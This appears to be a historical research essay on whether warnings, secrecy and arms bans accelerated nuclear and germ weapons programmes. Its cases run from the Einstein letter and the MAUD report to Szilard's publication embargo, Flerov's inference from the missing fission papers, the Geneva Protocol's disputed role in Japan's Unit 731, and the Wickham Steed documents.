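Oliphant flew to the United States in August 1941 to find out why the Americans had ignored the British reports. In the usual account, given by the Nuclear Museum, he learned that Briggs had locked them in a safe without showing them to his committee. Oliphant went to see Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley. According to *Physics Today*, Lawrence took the case to Compton and to James Conant, the chemist who chaired the National Defense Research Committee. *The indiscretion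 of Mark Oliphant* (Holden, 2018) concludes that Oliphant broke the secrecy rules at Berkeley to get the two countries working together faster.

Besides the copy in Briggs's safe, there was a draft of the MAUD report that Bush and Conant received from their London office in July, before Oliphant arrived, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, which reprints an official American history. A second review from the National Academy had just disappointed Bush. He and Conant strengthened the uranium committee and asked the Academy to check the British figures. On 9 October, without waiting for the answer, Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Oliphant may have hurried people who already had the report, but it is hard to say by how much.

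Conant's change of mind shows that the British had added a credible plan for a bomb. He had been urging Bush to put the uranium project aside until after the war. The Nuclear Museum (2014) quotes him telling Lawrence and Compton in September 1941 that they were now offering him plans for a definite and highly effective weapon, and that if anyone was going to make it, "we must do it first". American scientists had feared a German bomb since 1939, but officials provided only $6,000 while they thought a bomb was a distant prospect, and far more once they had a credible plan.

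Wellerstein is probably right that the absence of Einstein's letter would have changed little, but this does not show that warnings in general made little difference. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum, which expressed the same fear, would still have existed. Ruzza agrees with Wellerstein about the letter's absence, but for nearly the opposite reason. He believes that the letter mattered, and that Szilard was so determined that he would have found another supporter or messenger. Refugees from Hitler would very likely have worried about what he might do with uranium in any case.

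The Nuclear Museum disagrees and calls the letter "vital" because the committee it led to eventually grew into the full project. A better argument for the letter's importance is its support for the research that led to plutonium, a new element that forms in a uranium reactor and can also fuel a bomb. The MAUD Committee dismissed plutonium, but the Americans used it in their first test and in the Nagasaki bomb. Einstein wrote to support this research and Briggs's $6,000 kept it going. Without the letter, it might have started later. But the Hiroshima bomb used uranium-235, as the British had proposed, and was ready within weeks of the plutonium test.

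The government helped make the letter famous. Wellerstein notes that officials put copies of it into many early copies of Smyth's report, and suggests that they found it a convenient justification because it was hard to argue with a well-known pacifist who had thought the bomb necessary. Einstein came to regret the letter, and *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997) reports that he called it the greatest mistake of his life. He also said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. These remarks are good evidence of why he signed the letter, but very little evidence of what effect his signing had.

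### A rival who had dropped out

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable. German chemists had discovered fission, Germany had some of the best physicists in the world and controlled the Czech uranium mines, and from the spring of 1940 a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was working on uranium. The Americans had little reliable intelligence about any of this until late in the war. Szilard recalls that in early 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, put it at ten per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Rabi was talking about the physics, but his reasoning also applied to the chance of a German bomb.

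The Germans decided in June 1942 not to attempt a full bomb project. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists thought it would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the men and materials for other things. The German work never got beyond the laboratory. The Americans were expanding their own project into a full bomb programme in 1942, and they did not learn how little the Germans had done until an intelligence mission called Alsos investigated late in the war.

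In *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022), Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risk, makes this the centre of an argument about races in general. He describes the Manhattan Project as a sprint against an opponent who was not running. In 1944 the project took 0.4% of US GDP. It did not deter Hitler from building or using a bomb, since he had none, and Belfield argues that its main effect was to bring nuclear weapons into the world earlier, perhaps by a decade. Germany and other powers considered the cost during the war and decided against a sprint. He thinks the United States would probably have done the same if its leading scientists had not pressed for the bomb and volunteered to build it.

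Belfield draws a parallel with the "missile gap". In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the Gaither Report warned the American government that it was falling behind in intercontinental missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, believed that the country was again in a desperate race with a totalitarian enemy. According to intelligence estimates in 1958, the Soviet Union could have several hundred of these missiles within two or three years. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four, all at one site, while the United States had about forty.

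The comparison is useful but not exact. The United States test-fired an intercontinental missile, unsuccessfully, in June 1957, before Sputnik and the report. The warning therefore cannot have started that programme, although it may well have made it larger and faster. The Soviet lead was also partly real, since the Soviets carried out the first successful test. The Americans were wrong about how many missiles the Soviets would build.

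Christian Ruhl thought Belfield's essay suffered from hindsight because it did not ask what would have followed if the scientists' worst fears had been correct. In 1942, one possible outcome was that a murderous regime would get the bomb first. Someone who does not know what an enemy is doing has to weigh how bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right given what they knew. He and Ruhl later wrote *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2022), which goes further and calls the scientists "surely right" to lead the sprint in 1942. They still criticize the intelligence, arguing that with better information the United States could have used the resources for other war production and delayed the weapon.

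Another reader objected to Belfield's choice of cases. Belfield had based his lessons on two occasions when Americans overestimated a rival. He had mentioned only in passing that they also underestimated the Soviet Union, which they expected to need a decade to build an atomic bomb and which built one within four years of the war. Belfield conceded that he had selected his examples by their outcome. He said he had meant to tell a cautionary tale and did not know whether false alarms were more common than missed threats. His two cases therefore show that a mistaken fear can drive an enormous weapons programme, but not how likely a new warning is to be mistaken.

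### After the fear had gone

One reader asked Belfield whether the tragedy was the letter or the decision to carry on once the German programme was known to have ended. The decision to carry on is harder to defend. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, learned towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their project. He asked permission to leave because, as he wrote in 1985, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". Ellsberg, whom Belfield quotes, calls him the only scientist to resign and says the authorities threatened him with deportation to stop him from telling his colleagues why.

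Keeping Rotblat quiet may not have made much difference. Another of Belfield's readers points out that the other scientists at Los Alamos had the same information about Germany. Many of them had joined because of Hitler, and nearly all stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test took place ten weeks later. Szilard, who had done much to start the work, spent those weeks on a petition to prevent the use of the bomb against Japan. Neither President Truman nor the Secretary of War ever saw it.

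Similarly, Belfield remarks that the United States did not slow its missile programme when it learned in 1961 that the missile gap was imaginary. By 1945 the government had spent most of the atomic bomb project's $2 billion, was still at war with Japan, and was within months of having a weapon that the MAUD Committee had thought worth building in any case. Fear of Germany explains why many of the scientists began this work, but by the end the project could continue without that fear.

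### An earlier bomb, or a bomb at all

Roosevelt heard Einstein's warning before he had decided anything about uranium, and he seems to have appointed the committee because of the danger from Germany. The letter falls short as an example of a warning that accelerated development only because the evidence suggests it did not bring the bomb sooner, apart from some possible help to the plutonium work.

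The Frisch–Peierls memorandum has a much stronger claim to having accelerated the bomb's development. The British formed the MAUD Committee to examine it, and the committee reported before Bush visited Roosevelt. Wellerstein thinks it unlikely that the Americans would have had a bomb by the summer of 1945 without the British push. It is harder to say how much the warning contributed to that push. Frisch and Peierls sent the warning with their calculation of the bomb's size, and a government at war might have wanted such a bomb even if they had never mentioned Germany.

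Nuclear weapons might still have been developed without the warnings. Fission was public knowledge by early 1939. Wellerstein quotes a letter in which Lawrence claimed that, if the Germans had kept the discovery to themselves, the physicist Abelson would have made it in America within a few weeks. Once fission was known, as the MAUD Committee saw, any capable physicist could work out the general approach, and any government could fear that another would build a bomb first.

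The warnings could have brought the bomb forward by months if another wartime push would soon have replaced the British one, or by as much as Belfield's decade if no government would have paid for the factories in peacetime. Belfield's figure seems high, because the United States and the Soviet Union would have had reason to fear each other after 1945 with or without Hitler. But even a year's delay would have mattered, because the war with Japan would very probably have ended without the bomb, and the first governments to own nuclear weapons would have had to decide what to do with them in peacetime.

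## Secrecy as a signal: the missing fission papers and the Soviet bomb

Frisch and Peierls kept their calculation secret by showing it to very few people. A year earlier, Szilard had taken on the harder task of persuading physicists in several countries to stop publishing their findings on uranium, so that Germany couldn't learn from them. He failed in 1939 but largely succeeded in 1940. A Soviet physicist then noticed that the papers had stopped and guessed that the research was being kept secret.

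### The campaign of 1939

Szilard had wanted such an arrangement since 1935, when he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that dangerous results should go only to nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists found the idea of secrecy alien to science, according to *Scientists with a secret*, a history of the campaign (Weart, 1976).

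The discovery of fission gave Szilard a better case for secrecy. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that if fission released neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible, which could lead to bombs that would be especially dangerous in the hands of certain governments. He suggested that perhaps nobody should publish on the subject, and promised to send a cable if he and his colleagues decided anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came. Joliot's colleague Lew Kowarski later recalled that they assumed the idea had been dropped: "We simply published." Their first paper on neutrons from fission appeared in *Nature* on 18 March.

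Fermi's first response to Szilard's proposal was "Nuts!" But when he met Szilard and Teller in Washington that month, they outvoted him, and he accepted the majority's decision to delay the Columbia papers. When they heard about the French paper, Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that the French had not yet published the crucial number of neutrons per fission. He also expected Joliot to agree to secrecy if the Americans kept withholding their papers, because otherwise they could read his results while he could not read theirs.

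Szilard's friends now organised a scheme. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, cabled the plan to Hans Halban, another member of Joliot's group. Physicists would still send papers to the journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Blackett, who had once told Szilard that he would have no luck in England, promised to support the plan. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could hide important results from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait.

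Joliot's group answered that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", and the next day Joliot cabled that his opinion was to publish. He disliked secrecy on principle. His group also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia department. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written. If others published first, Joliot's group could lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power, which it thought was much closer than a bomb. The group expected manuscripts passed around four countries to reach Germany anyway. An American news service had also wrongly reported that physicists in Washington had announced the same discovery in February.

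George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, then decided that the Americans should publish too. Szilard says that a misunderstanding contributed to this decision. Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois knew the Columbia results, and Rabi concluded that they had leaked. But Szilard himself had told the physicist, under a promise of secrecy.

### What the French results set off

On 22 April Joliot's group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the error made a chain reaction look easier than it was. In Germany, the physicist Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education. Independently, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth told the War Office that the new physics would probably make a far more powerful explosive possible. Ord (2022) writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that a secret German meeting on fission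 took place on 29 April, a week after the French paper, and that a secret War Office project followed immediately. In Britain, G. P. Thomson warned his government and began experimenting with uranium.

Weart concludes that Szilard's effort came "within an inch of success" and failed disastrously. The timing supports him, since the German scientists wrote to their government almost as soon as they could have read the paper. Few laboratories could have made the measurement, and only Joliot's group and Columbia's were trying. But the idea of a chain reaction came easily once fission was known. Ord notes that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each had it independently within about a week. Somebody in Germany would probably have had it too, and counted the neutrons before long. Silence in April might have delayed the German project by some months, but it would also have kept the neutron count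 from Thomson.

Joliot published his measurement with power stations in mind, not as a warning, and the Germans drew the military conclusion themselves. Szilard did give a warning, in a letter that asked for silence because uranium might make a bomb. Wellerstein told Grace that the campaign, though it failed, primed other physicists to think about weapons. Szilard could safely send such a letter only to people he trusted not to build a bomb for Hitler.

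### The graphite measurements

When war broke out in September, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but the Americans continued. Szilard urged Briggs's uranium committee to organise secrecy, and proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up the chance to build a reputation. In April 1940 an admiral at one of the committee's meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to hold back the graphite paper he was using to press the government.

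Szilard's most valuable secret was a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a light material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite would work. When Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, Fermi "really lost his temper", but this time Pegram sided with Szilard.

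German physicists had to measure graphite for themselves. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and a colleague reported that it absorbed a substantial share of the neutrons. In Weart's account, the Germans then gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which they never got enough of. He thinks that if Fermi had published, the course of the war might conceivably have changed.

Historians have since questioned whether Bothe's errors led Germany to abandon graphite, a claim that Park and colleagues re-examine in *Myths of nuclear graphite in World War II, with original translations* (2025). An earlier version, *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024), stresses how close the Americans also came to ruling graphite out. A summary by EPJ, the study's publisher, points to high-purity graphite, which the American programme had in abundance. Because impurities absorb neutrons, a physicist can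 measure a block of ordinary graphite correctly and still overestimate how many neutrons carbon itself absorbs. The Germans would have learned from Fermi's figure that purer graphite was worth having, but they would still have had to make it by the ton.

Even with a working reactor, Germany would also have been a long way from a bomb, and in 1942 its leaders decided against a full bomb project for reasons mostly unrelated to graphite. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study of Szilard that Grace wrote for the institute, concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project on average, across the ways events might have gone. It adds that this may have made little difference, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. That seems fair. The secrecy took little effort and could have mattered a great deal if Germany had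 tried harder.

In May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce the element later named plutonium. Szilard bluffed him into withholding it by replying that his own paper was secret, which implied an official policy that did not exist. In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of this process without seeing its connection to fission, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then arranged for journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything that Americans published on the subject. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley discovered plutonium that December and submitted two letters about it to the *Physical Review*, but the details did not appear until after the war,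 according to *Inference*, a review of science.

### What Flerov noticed

Georgy Flerov was one of the people most likely to notice the absence of such papers. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron. Soviet work on fission stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941, and Flerov was soon training as an engineer for bomber aircraft. Shamberg (2001) recounts in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* that Flerov noticed that American, British and German journals no longer carried anything on uranium fission or chain reactions. He inferred that all three countries were developing nuclear weapons.

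Shamberg dates the start of the silence to the autumn of 1941. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) dates it to the end of 1940, which fits better with the start of Breit's committee.

The papers may have been missing because Western physicists had moved to other war work, such as radar or explosives. Soviet physicists had also stopped working on fission, because they had gone to fight or were busy with other war work. Igor Kurchatov, who had supervised Flerov's research, was protecting ships from magnetic mines. Flerov was right that the Americans and the British were building a bomb, but he wrongly concluded from the same evidence that Germany was building one too.

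Flerov wrote to leading physicists, the Academy of Sciences and government officials but got almost no response. In 1942 he sent Kurchatov pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb, and when Kurchatov did not reply, he wrote to Stalin. He warned that if the West built a bomb first, there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter.

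### Letters and spies

Stalin's government had better evidence by then. In September 1941 a Soviet agent in London, whom Shamberg identifies as Donald Maclean of the Foreign Office, reported that a British committee expected a bomb to be possible within two years. Stalin suspected that the first reports were disinformation meant to make him waste resources. But more arrived, and in March 1942 Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, had enough to write a letter describing the British work and recommending that the Soviet Union coordinate its own. According to Shamberg, Flerov wrote his letter to Stalin in the middle of 1942.

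On 28 September 1942 the State Defence Committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume work on uranium and report by the following April on whether a bomb was possible. Shamberg judges that Flerov's letter was not decisive and was simply added to the intelligence reports. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute that grew out of the project, say the leadership listened to several scientists whose opinions the intelligence supported. Both sides have an interest in the answer, and Shamberg complains of Russian publications that make the spies the fathers of the bomb. Judging by the dates alone, the spies have a stronger claim than the scientists to having prompted the order.

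The silence may have had more influence through the spies than through Flerov. Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran scientific intelligence for the secret police, also noticed that Western journals had stopped printing articles on uranium. He asked Soviet intelligence officers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany to find out where the research was being done. If his request led to the report from London, the missing papers helped to start the Soviet project after all. But Shamberg doesn't date the request or connect it to the report.

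Soviet scientists had also proposed work on uranium before or shortly after foreign papers stopped appearing. In July 1940 three members of the Academy told the government that Britain, the United States and Germany were working "feverishly" on nuclear energy, and asked for measures to keep the Soviet Union from falling behind. That year Viktor Maslov and two colleagues in Kharkov applied to register an invention that used uranium as an explosive and a poison. Yulii Khariton, later a leading designer of the Soviet bomb, thought the invention had nothing to do with a real atomic bomb.

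In February 1941 Maslov wrote to Marshal Timoshenko, the defence commissar, asking for a uranium laboratory (Maslov, 1941). He began by citing the results of "numerous recent research papers (most of them published abroad)", which pointed to a chain reaction in uranium-235. A cubic metre of uranium oxide, he wrote, could release as much energy as the great dam on the Dnieper produced in 25 years. Leading scientists in Moscow had strongly criticised the idea, and he did not get his military programme. According to Shamberg, most Soviet experts expected a technical solution to take at least 15 to 20 years.

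Maslov argued from openly published physics and Flerov from the lack of published fission papers, but neither could show the government that anyone had a workable plan for a bomb. The agents in London could, and Moscow received an outline of the British findings at about the same time as those findings moved Bush and Roosevelt to act in 1941.

Even then, the Soviet response was small. Kurchatov became head of the new laboratory in 1943 and started with 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes and 30,000 roubles. By the end of April 1944 he had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. That September, Kurchatov (1944) wrote to Beria that the situation was still "completely unsatisfactory" compared with the enormous effort abroad. The government gave the project top priority only in August 1945, after the United States had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If Flerov's letters did lead work to start earlier,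 the Soviet Union got a modest laboratory somewhat sooner as a result.

### Who could read the silence

German physicists could see the same gap in the journals. In 1945 the British held ten of them at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. Wellerstein's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) quotes Otto Hahn saying that he could tell the Americans were interested from the scientific material that two collaborators had sent him up to 1940. But one of the others apparently told Werner Heisenberg in private that they had known nothing of the American preparations. The Germans understood fission at least as well as Flerov did, but perhaps they inferred less from the missing papers because they had already decided that a bomb would take too long to matter in the war.

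Joliot's publication gave the Germans a measurement they could use. When the Americans stopped publishing, they withheld measurements but gave Flerov a clue to how important they thought fission was. In Bostrom's terms, they reduced a data hazard and created an attention hazard. The attention hazard was probably the smaller danger in this case, since Soviet agents were about to supply much more than a clue. It was also limited to people who knew what the journals should have contained. Flerov had worked on fission and could tell which results should have come next, but most readers would not have found it odd that a wartime physics journal had nothing about uranium.

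## The 1925 ban on germ warfare and Japan's biological weapons programme

In 1925 governments agreed at Geneva not to use germs in war. According to a popular story, the ban convinced a Japanese army doctor named Ishii Shiro that germ weapons must be worth having, much as physicists' silence about fission later convinced Flerov that fission mattered. The historians who repeat the story offer very little evidence for it. Ishii went on to found Unit 731, which killed thousands of prisoners in experiments. If the story is true, the ban helped to start the largest germ-weapon programme of its day.

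### What the Geneva Protocol banned

The Geneva Protocol prohibited the use in war of poisonous gases and "bacteriological methods of warfare", but left governments free to develop, produce and stockpile both (Zanders, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). The ban applied only between parties, so a government that had joined could still use germs against a state that had not. It could also retaliate if an enemy used them first. Many governments stated these exceptions explicitly when they joined. In *The Tyranny of Experts*, Nordmann (2008) counts forty-two that attached reservations, and notes that Japan signed in 1925 but did not ratify until the 1970s.

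A general who wanted germ weapons could therefore read the Protocol and find nothing in it to stop him from building them.

### How germs came into a treaty about gas

In the early 1920s the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, was worried about poison gas. In 1922 Lord Robert Cecil, a British politician who represented South Africa at the League, warned that "the whole department of bacteriological attack" might also develop as science progressed. Zanders says this was the first mention of germ warfare in the League's public records. Cecil wanted a small committee to tell the public what future weapons would do to them, without giving "information which might be utilised in undesirable ways". He had noticed the problem that Bostrom later named, and hoped to avoid it by publishing the weapons' effects but not the methods.

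Four bacteriologists advised the committee, which reported in 1924. They found it hard to see a military use for germs, because nobody could measure or confine an epidemic, and it might cross borders and outlast the war. The committee concluded that germs could not paralyse an enemy's defences, although scientific progress might one day make them formidable. The League's Assembly had asked that the report receive the "fullest publicity", but the League never officially released it.

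In May 1925 a conference on the arms trade met in Geneva. The American delegation proposed a ban on exporting poison gas, and General Kazimierz Sosnkowski of Poland immediately asked for the ban to cover germs too. Specialists have speculated for decades about Poland's motives. Other delegates objected that an export ban would favour countries able to make their own gas, so the conference turned to banning the use of these weapons instead.

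The new draft left germs out. On 8 June Sosnkowski argued for putting them back. He said an army could produce them "more easily, more cheaply and with absolute secrecy" than gas, and that they would spread to civilians, animals and crops whatever the army intended. Theodore Burton, the head of the American delegation, replied that his instructions did not cover the subject. But he called germ warfare "so revolting and so foul" that every civilised nation must condemn it, and immediately accepted the amendment.

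Burton was disgusted by germ weapons, and the League's own advisers doubted they would be much use, so an officer who took the ban as proof that they worked would have misunderstood both. The mistake would have been easy to make, because the ban was public and the League had not officially released the advisers' doubts. Sosnkowski's speech gave much more reason to pursue germ weapons than the ban did, because it presented them as cheap weapons that could be prepared in secret. Japan had a delegate at the conference, so a report of the speech may have reached Tokyo, but it is only a guess that Ishii heard of it.

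### "It is said"

Pacific Atrocities Education's *Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program* gives the usual account, in which Ishii saw an opportunity in the Protocol because he thought a weapon every country was ready to ban might help Japan expand. Lewis and colleagues make a similar claim. Davison (2005), in *The Role of Scientific Discovery*, writes that Japan saw the Protocol as confirmation that germ weapons were useful, and cites only a 1999 overview by the American historian Sheldon Harris.

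Tsuneishi Keiichi, Japan's leading specialist on the subject, is more careful. In *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* (2005), he writes "It is said" before the claim that the Protocol convinced Ishii, and gives no source for it. He probably chose those words deliberately, because elsewhere in the essay he gives a reference for a remark Ishii made in 1941 and dates the oldest official document yet found on Unit 731 to April 1936.

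Harris did not always tell this story. In *Japanese Biomedical Experimentation During the World-War-II Era*, he describes how the programme began without mentioning the Protocol. He writes that Ishii had become a convert to germ warfare by 1926. *Faustian Deals, ‘Factories of Death’ in WWII*, a 1994 Los Angeles Times article on Harris's book about the programme, dates the conversion to the late 1920s and attributes it to Ishii's belief that germ weapons would be cheap and effective.

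Nordmann repeats another version from a history by Jeanne Guillemin, in which the head of the Japanese programme liked the Protocol because so many countries had joined it. He assumed that they would have no germ weapons of their own and would be defenceless. In this version he already thought germ weapons were powerful, and the treaty only led him to think that his enemies would not have them. His reasoning was poor, since the Protocol allowed its members to prepare both weapons and defences, and Nordmann says that the assumption proved false. But the same assumption would tempt an aggressor even if everybody already knew all there was to know about germs, and governments could not remove the temptation by wording a ban more discreetly.

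None of these accounts quotes Ishii on the Protocol or cites a document from the 1920s. *Unit 731 & the American Cover Up* (Dyson, 2022) recounts that Unit 731 destroyed buildings and papers in the last days of the war, so better evidence may once have existed. If the story goes back to something Ishii said after 1945, it needs extra caution. He was then offering American investigators pieces of information while holding out for a written promise not to prosecute him, and he might well have wanted to say that Western governments had given him the idea.

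### Ishii's other reasons

Ishii's interest in germs did not depend on the treaty. He joined the army after taking his medical degree in 1920 and was completing a doctorate in microbiology by 1926. Harris describes him as a brilliant and unstable ultranationalist who promoted germ warfare partly to advance his own career. An army that wanted germ weapons would need microbiologists, and probably few others in it had his training.

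Ishii travelled widely abroad from the spring of 1928 and collected research on biological warfare, according to Pacific Atrocities Education. Tsuneishi says Ishii spent two years studying American and European research facilities, and that the army's germ-weapon laboratory in Tokyo opened on his initiative after he returned. Ishii told his superiors that bacteria would cost less than other weapons.

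Ishii also had powerful friends. Koizumi Chikahiko, a leading military scientist, thought he was "a strange one" but good at his work, and helped him become professor of immunology at the army's medical college in Tokyo. General Nagata Tetsuzan, who ran the army's Military Affairs Bureau in 1934, got him out of trouble with the law. Araki Sadao, the war minister, also supported him. With their help, Ishii was promoted every three years until he was a lieutenant general.

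Harris writes that Ishii was already experimenting on people in Tokyo in 1930, but could not do so on a large scale there without attracting attention. Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 and 1932 gave him a secluded place to work and a supply of prisoners. The Kwantung Army, the semi-independent Japanese force that held the region, approved his plans, and his superiors gave him 300 men and 200,000 yen to begin.

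Davison quotes Harris's judgement that Japan also acted on defensive concerns and on a belief that China and the Soviet Union were sabotaging Japanese forces with germs. That belief could have led Japan to start a programme even if no one in Tokyo had considered the Geneva Protocol.

### The programme and its victims

According to Tsuneishi, experiments on prisoners in Manchuria began in 1933 with about ten doctors and a staff of about a hundred. Unit 731 became an official part of the army in 1936, with the emperor's approval. After the war with China spread in 1937, Ishii's network opened sister units in several Chinese cities, and by the end of 1939 it employed 10,045 people.

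Most of the victims were Chinese, and others included Koreans and Soviet prisoners. Surviving records document 850 deaths in experiments up to July 1943, but they omit some experiments from that period and don't cover the last two years of the war. Many specialists accept a figure of 3,000 deaths at the main site by 1945. Harris (1999), in *Japanese Medical Atrocities in World War II*, estimates that experiments killed 10,000 to 12,000 people. He thinks that perhaps 250,000 more died in attacks on Chinese towns and in the epidemics that followed, but warns that there are no firm data. The United States gave Ishii and his colleagues immunity in return for their results.

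The weapons were a military failure. An attack on the city of Ningbo in 1940 killed 106 people, and Ishii reported the following February that spreading disease deliberately was "not as easy as some people think, and as I once thought". During a campaign in 1942 more than 1,700 Japanese soldiers died, mostly from a disease their own side had spread, and the army's general staff lost all confidence in germ weapons. If Ishii took the ban as evidence that such weapons worked, he was wrong, and the bacteriologists who advised the League in 1924 were closer to the truth.

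### Did the ban speed up Japan's programme?

Ishii very probably knew about the Protocol, since he was an army doctor studying microbes and his government had signed it. The timing also fits the claim that he acted because of the ban. He lobbied for germ weapons in the later 1920s, and the Tokyo laboratory opened in 1932. But that claim still rests on Tsuneishi's "It is said" and on Harris's overview, and Harris left it out when he later explained how the programme began.

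It is harder still to argue that Japan would have started later or built less without the Protocol. Germ warfare was already a known idea. German agents had infected horses and cattle bound for the Allies during the First World War, and France had begun its own research in 1922. Ishii's laboratory opened seven years after the Protocol, and the programme grew large only after Japan had taken Manchuria.

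Japan's programme arguably depended unusually heavily on Ishii, whom Harris calls the person most responsible for starting it. Without him, the army might have occupied Manchuria and never thought of using it to develop germ weapons. If the ban did turn him towards these weapons, it may have had enormous consequences. But his training, his ambition and what he learned abroad could easily have led him to the same idea without the ban.

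Some evidence suggests that the ban drew attention to germ weapons in other countries. Davison, drawing on the historian Erhard Geissler, reports that German interest in the 1920s apparently arose from worries about French and Soviet work and from the Geneva negotiations. In 1925 two German scientists reviewed which diseases might serve as weapons. Britain also became more interested after the agreement. Yet German work remained sporadic and had little support from the country's leaders, and Britain did not seriously investigate the subject until 1934, for other reasons. The treaty may have led military scientists to consider germ weapons, but a programme still needed a determined advocate and funding.

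### Did it hold anyone back?

France is the best example of restraint. In 1922 the director of a naval laboratory wrote a report on germ weapons that stressed intelligence about German research, and tests followed within a year. France ratified the Protocol in 1926, keeping the right to retaliate in kind. According to Davison, it limited its research from 1927 to 1934 because of that commitment. The work increased again in 1935 as relations with Germany worsened.

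Nordmann is more sceptical and judges that arms control agreements did little to limit germ weapons. He counts seven countries that pursued such weapons between the world wars, and says that all except Japan and the United States had ratified the Protocol before they began. This cannot be true of France, whose programme began before the Protocol existed. Nordmann also leaves France out of his case studies because he found little information on it, whereas Davison relies on a detailed history of the French programme by Olivier Lepick.

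Lepick's history suggests that the Protocol was not the only reason for the pause. The commission that oversaw the French work met in 1923 and not again until 1935, so it had stopped meeting well before France ratified the Protocol. He attributes the early research more to the dedication of a few scientists than to firm political will, so it might have dwindled anyway. But the claim that the Protocol slowed French research is supported by dates and a study of the programme, which makes it more credible than the claim that the Protocol inspired Ishii.

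## False reports of German germ weapons and the Allied programmes

Britain paid little attention to germ warfare until 1934, nine years after the Geneva Protocol banned it. That July, Henry Wickham Steed, a former editor of *The Times*, published what he said were secret German papers about spreading germs in the underground railways of London and Paris. Ten years later, Britain, Canada and the United States were working together on germ weapons, and the American programme alone eventually employed about 4,000 people. Germany, the enemy they mainly had in mind, turned out to have no germ arsenal. Steed's article helped start the British inquiries, but it was much less of a factor in the development of the weapons that followed.

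### Steed's documents

The article appeared in a monthly review, *The Nineteenth Century and After*. *Germs as New War Weapon*, an August 1934 newspaper report from Papers Past, quotes it at length. Steed said he had received the documents through "various non-Jewish channels" and found no serious reason to doubt them. Most purportedly came from an Air Gas Attack department in the German war ministry. In one, an expert known only as No. IX proposed releasing harmless bacteria to learn how germs or gas would spread through a city, and recommended studying the air currents in the Paris and London undergrounds.

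The oddest document was a dirty sheet of pencilled abbreviations, which Steed interpreted with expert help and a map of Paris. He believed it recorded how agents had released harmless bacteria at the Place de la Concorde on 18 August 1933 and collected them at Metro stations. By his reading, they had counted 1,124,781 colonies at one station and added the note "IX. is right!!!"

French scientists doubted any of this had happened. They said the bacteria would not have travelled so fast or in such numbers, and somebody would have noticed the equipment. Robert Debré, a professor of bacteriology in Paris, thought the Germans might have come up with such a plan. He suspected they wanted to terrorise civilians with a threat they would probably never carry out.

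The review's editor admitted that he could not verify the documents but published them anyway, arguing that even a forgery would have "a sinister significance" and that ordinary people should know what modern war threatened. The same reasoning would justify printing almost any frightening document. The Spectator's *Poison Germs in War* urged readers not to direct all their anger at Germany, because the war offices of other countries were surely running similar experiments. The magazine offered no evidence for this, but an official who believed it would have had a reason to start his own experiments.

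On 4 July the Conservative MP Sir Nicholas Grattan-Doyle asked about the documents in the House of Commons. Stanley Baldwin replied that the German government had officially denied the allegations (Hansard, 1934). He added that the authorities were already monitoring the London underground's vulnerability as part of their air-raid precautions, and refused to say more.

The epidemiologist Martin Hugh-Jones published a close study of the affair in 1992. According to a summary in Airminded's *The Wickham Steed affair in popular culture*, he judged the experiments scientifically worthless because they lacked proper controls. He suspected that they took place, but without orders from the German government. He thought the most likely culprits were over-enthusiastic students from a regular germ warfare course in Berlin for soldiers and civil defence workers. He also allowed that a Nazi or an anti-Nazi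 might have forged the papers and duped Steed.

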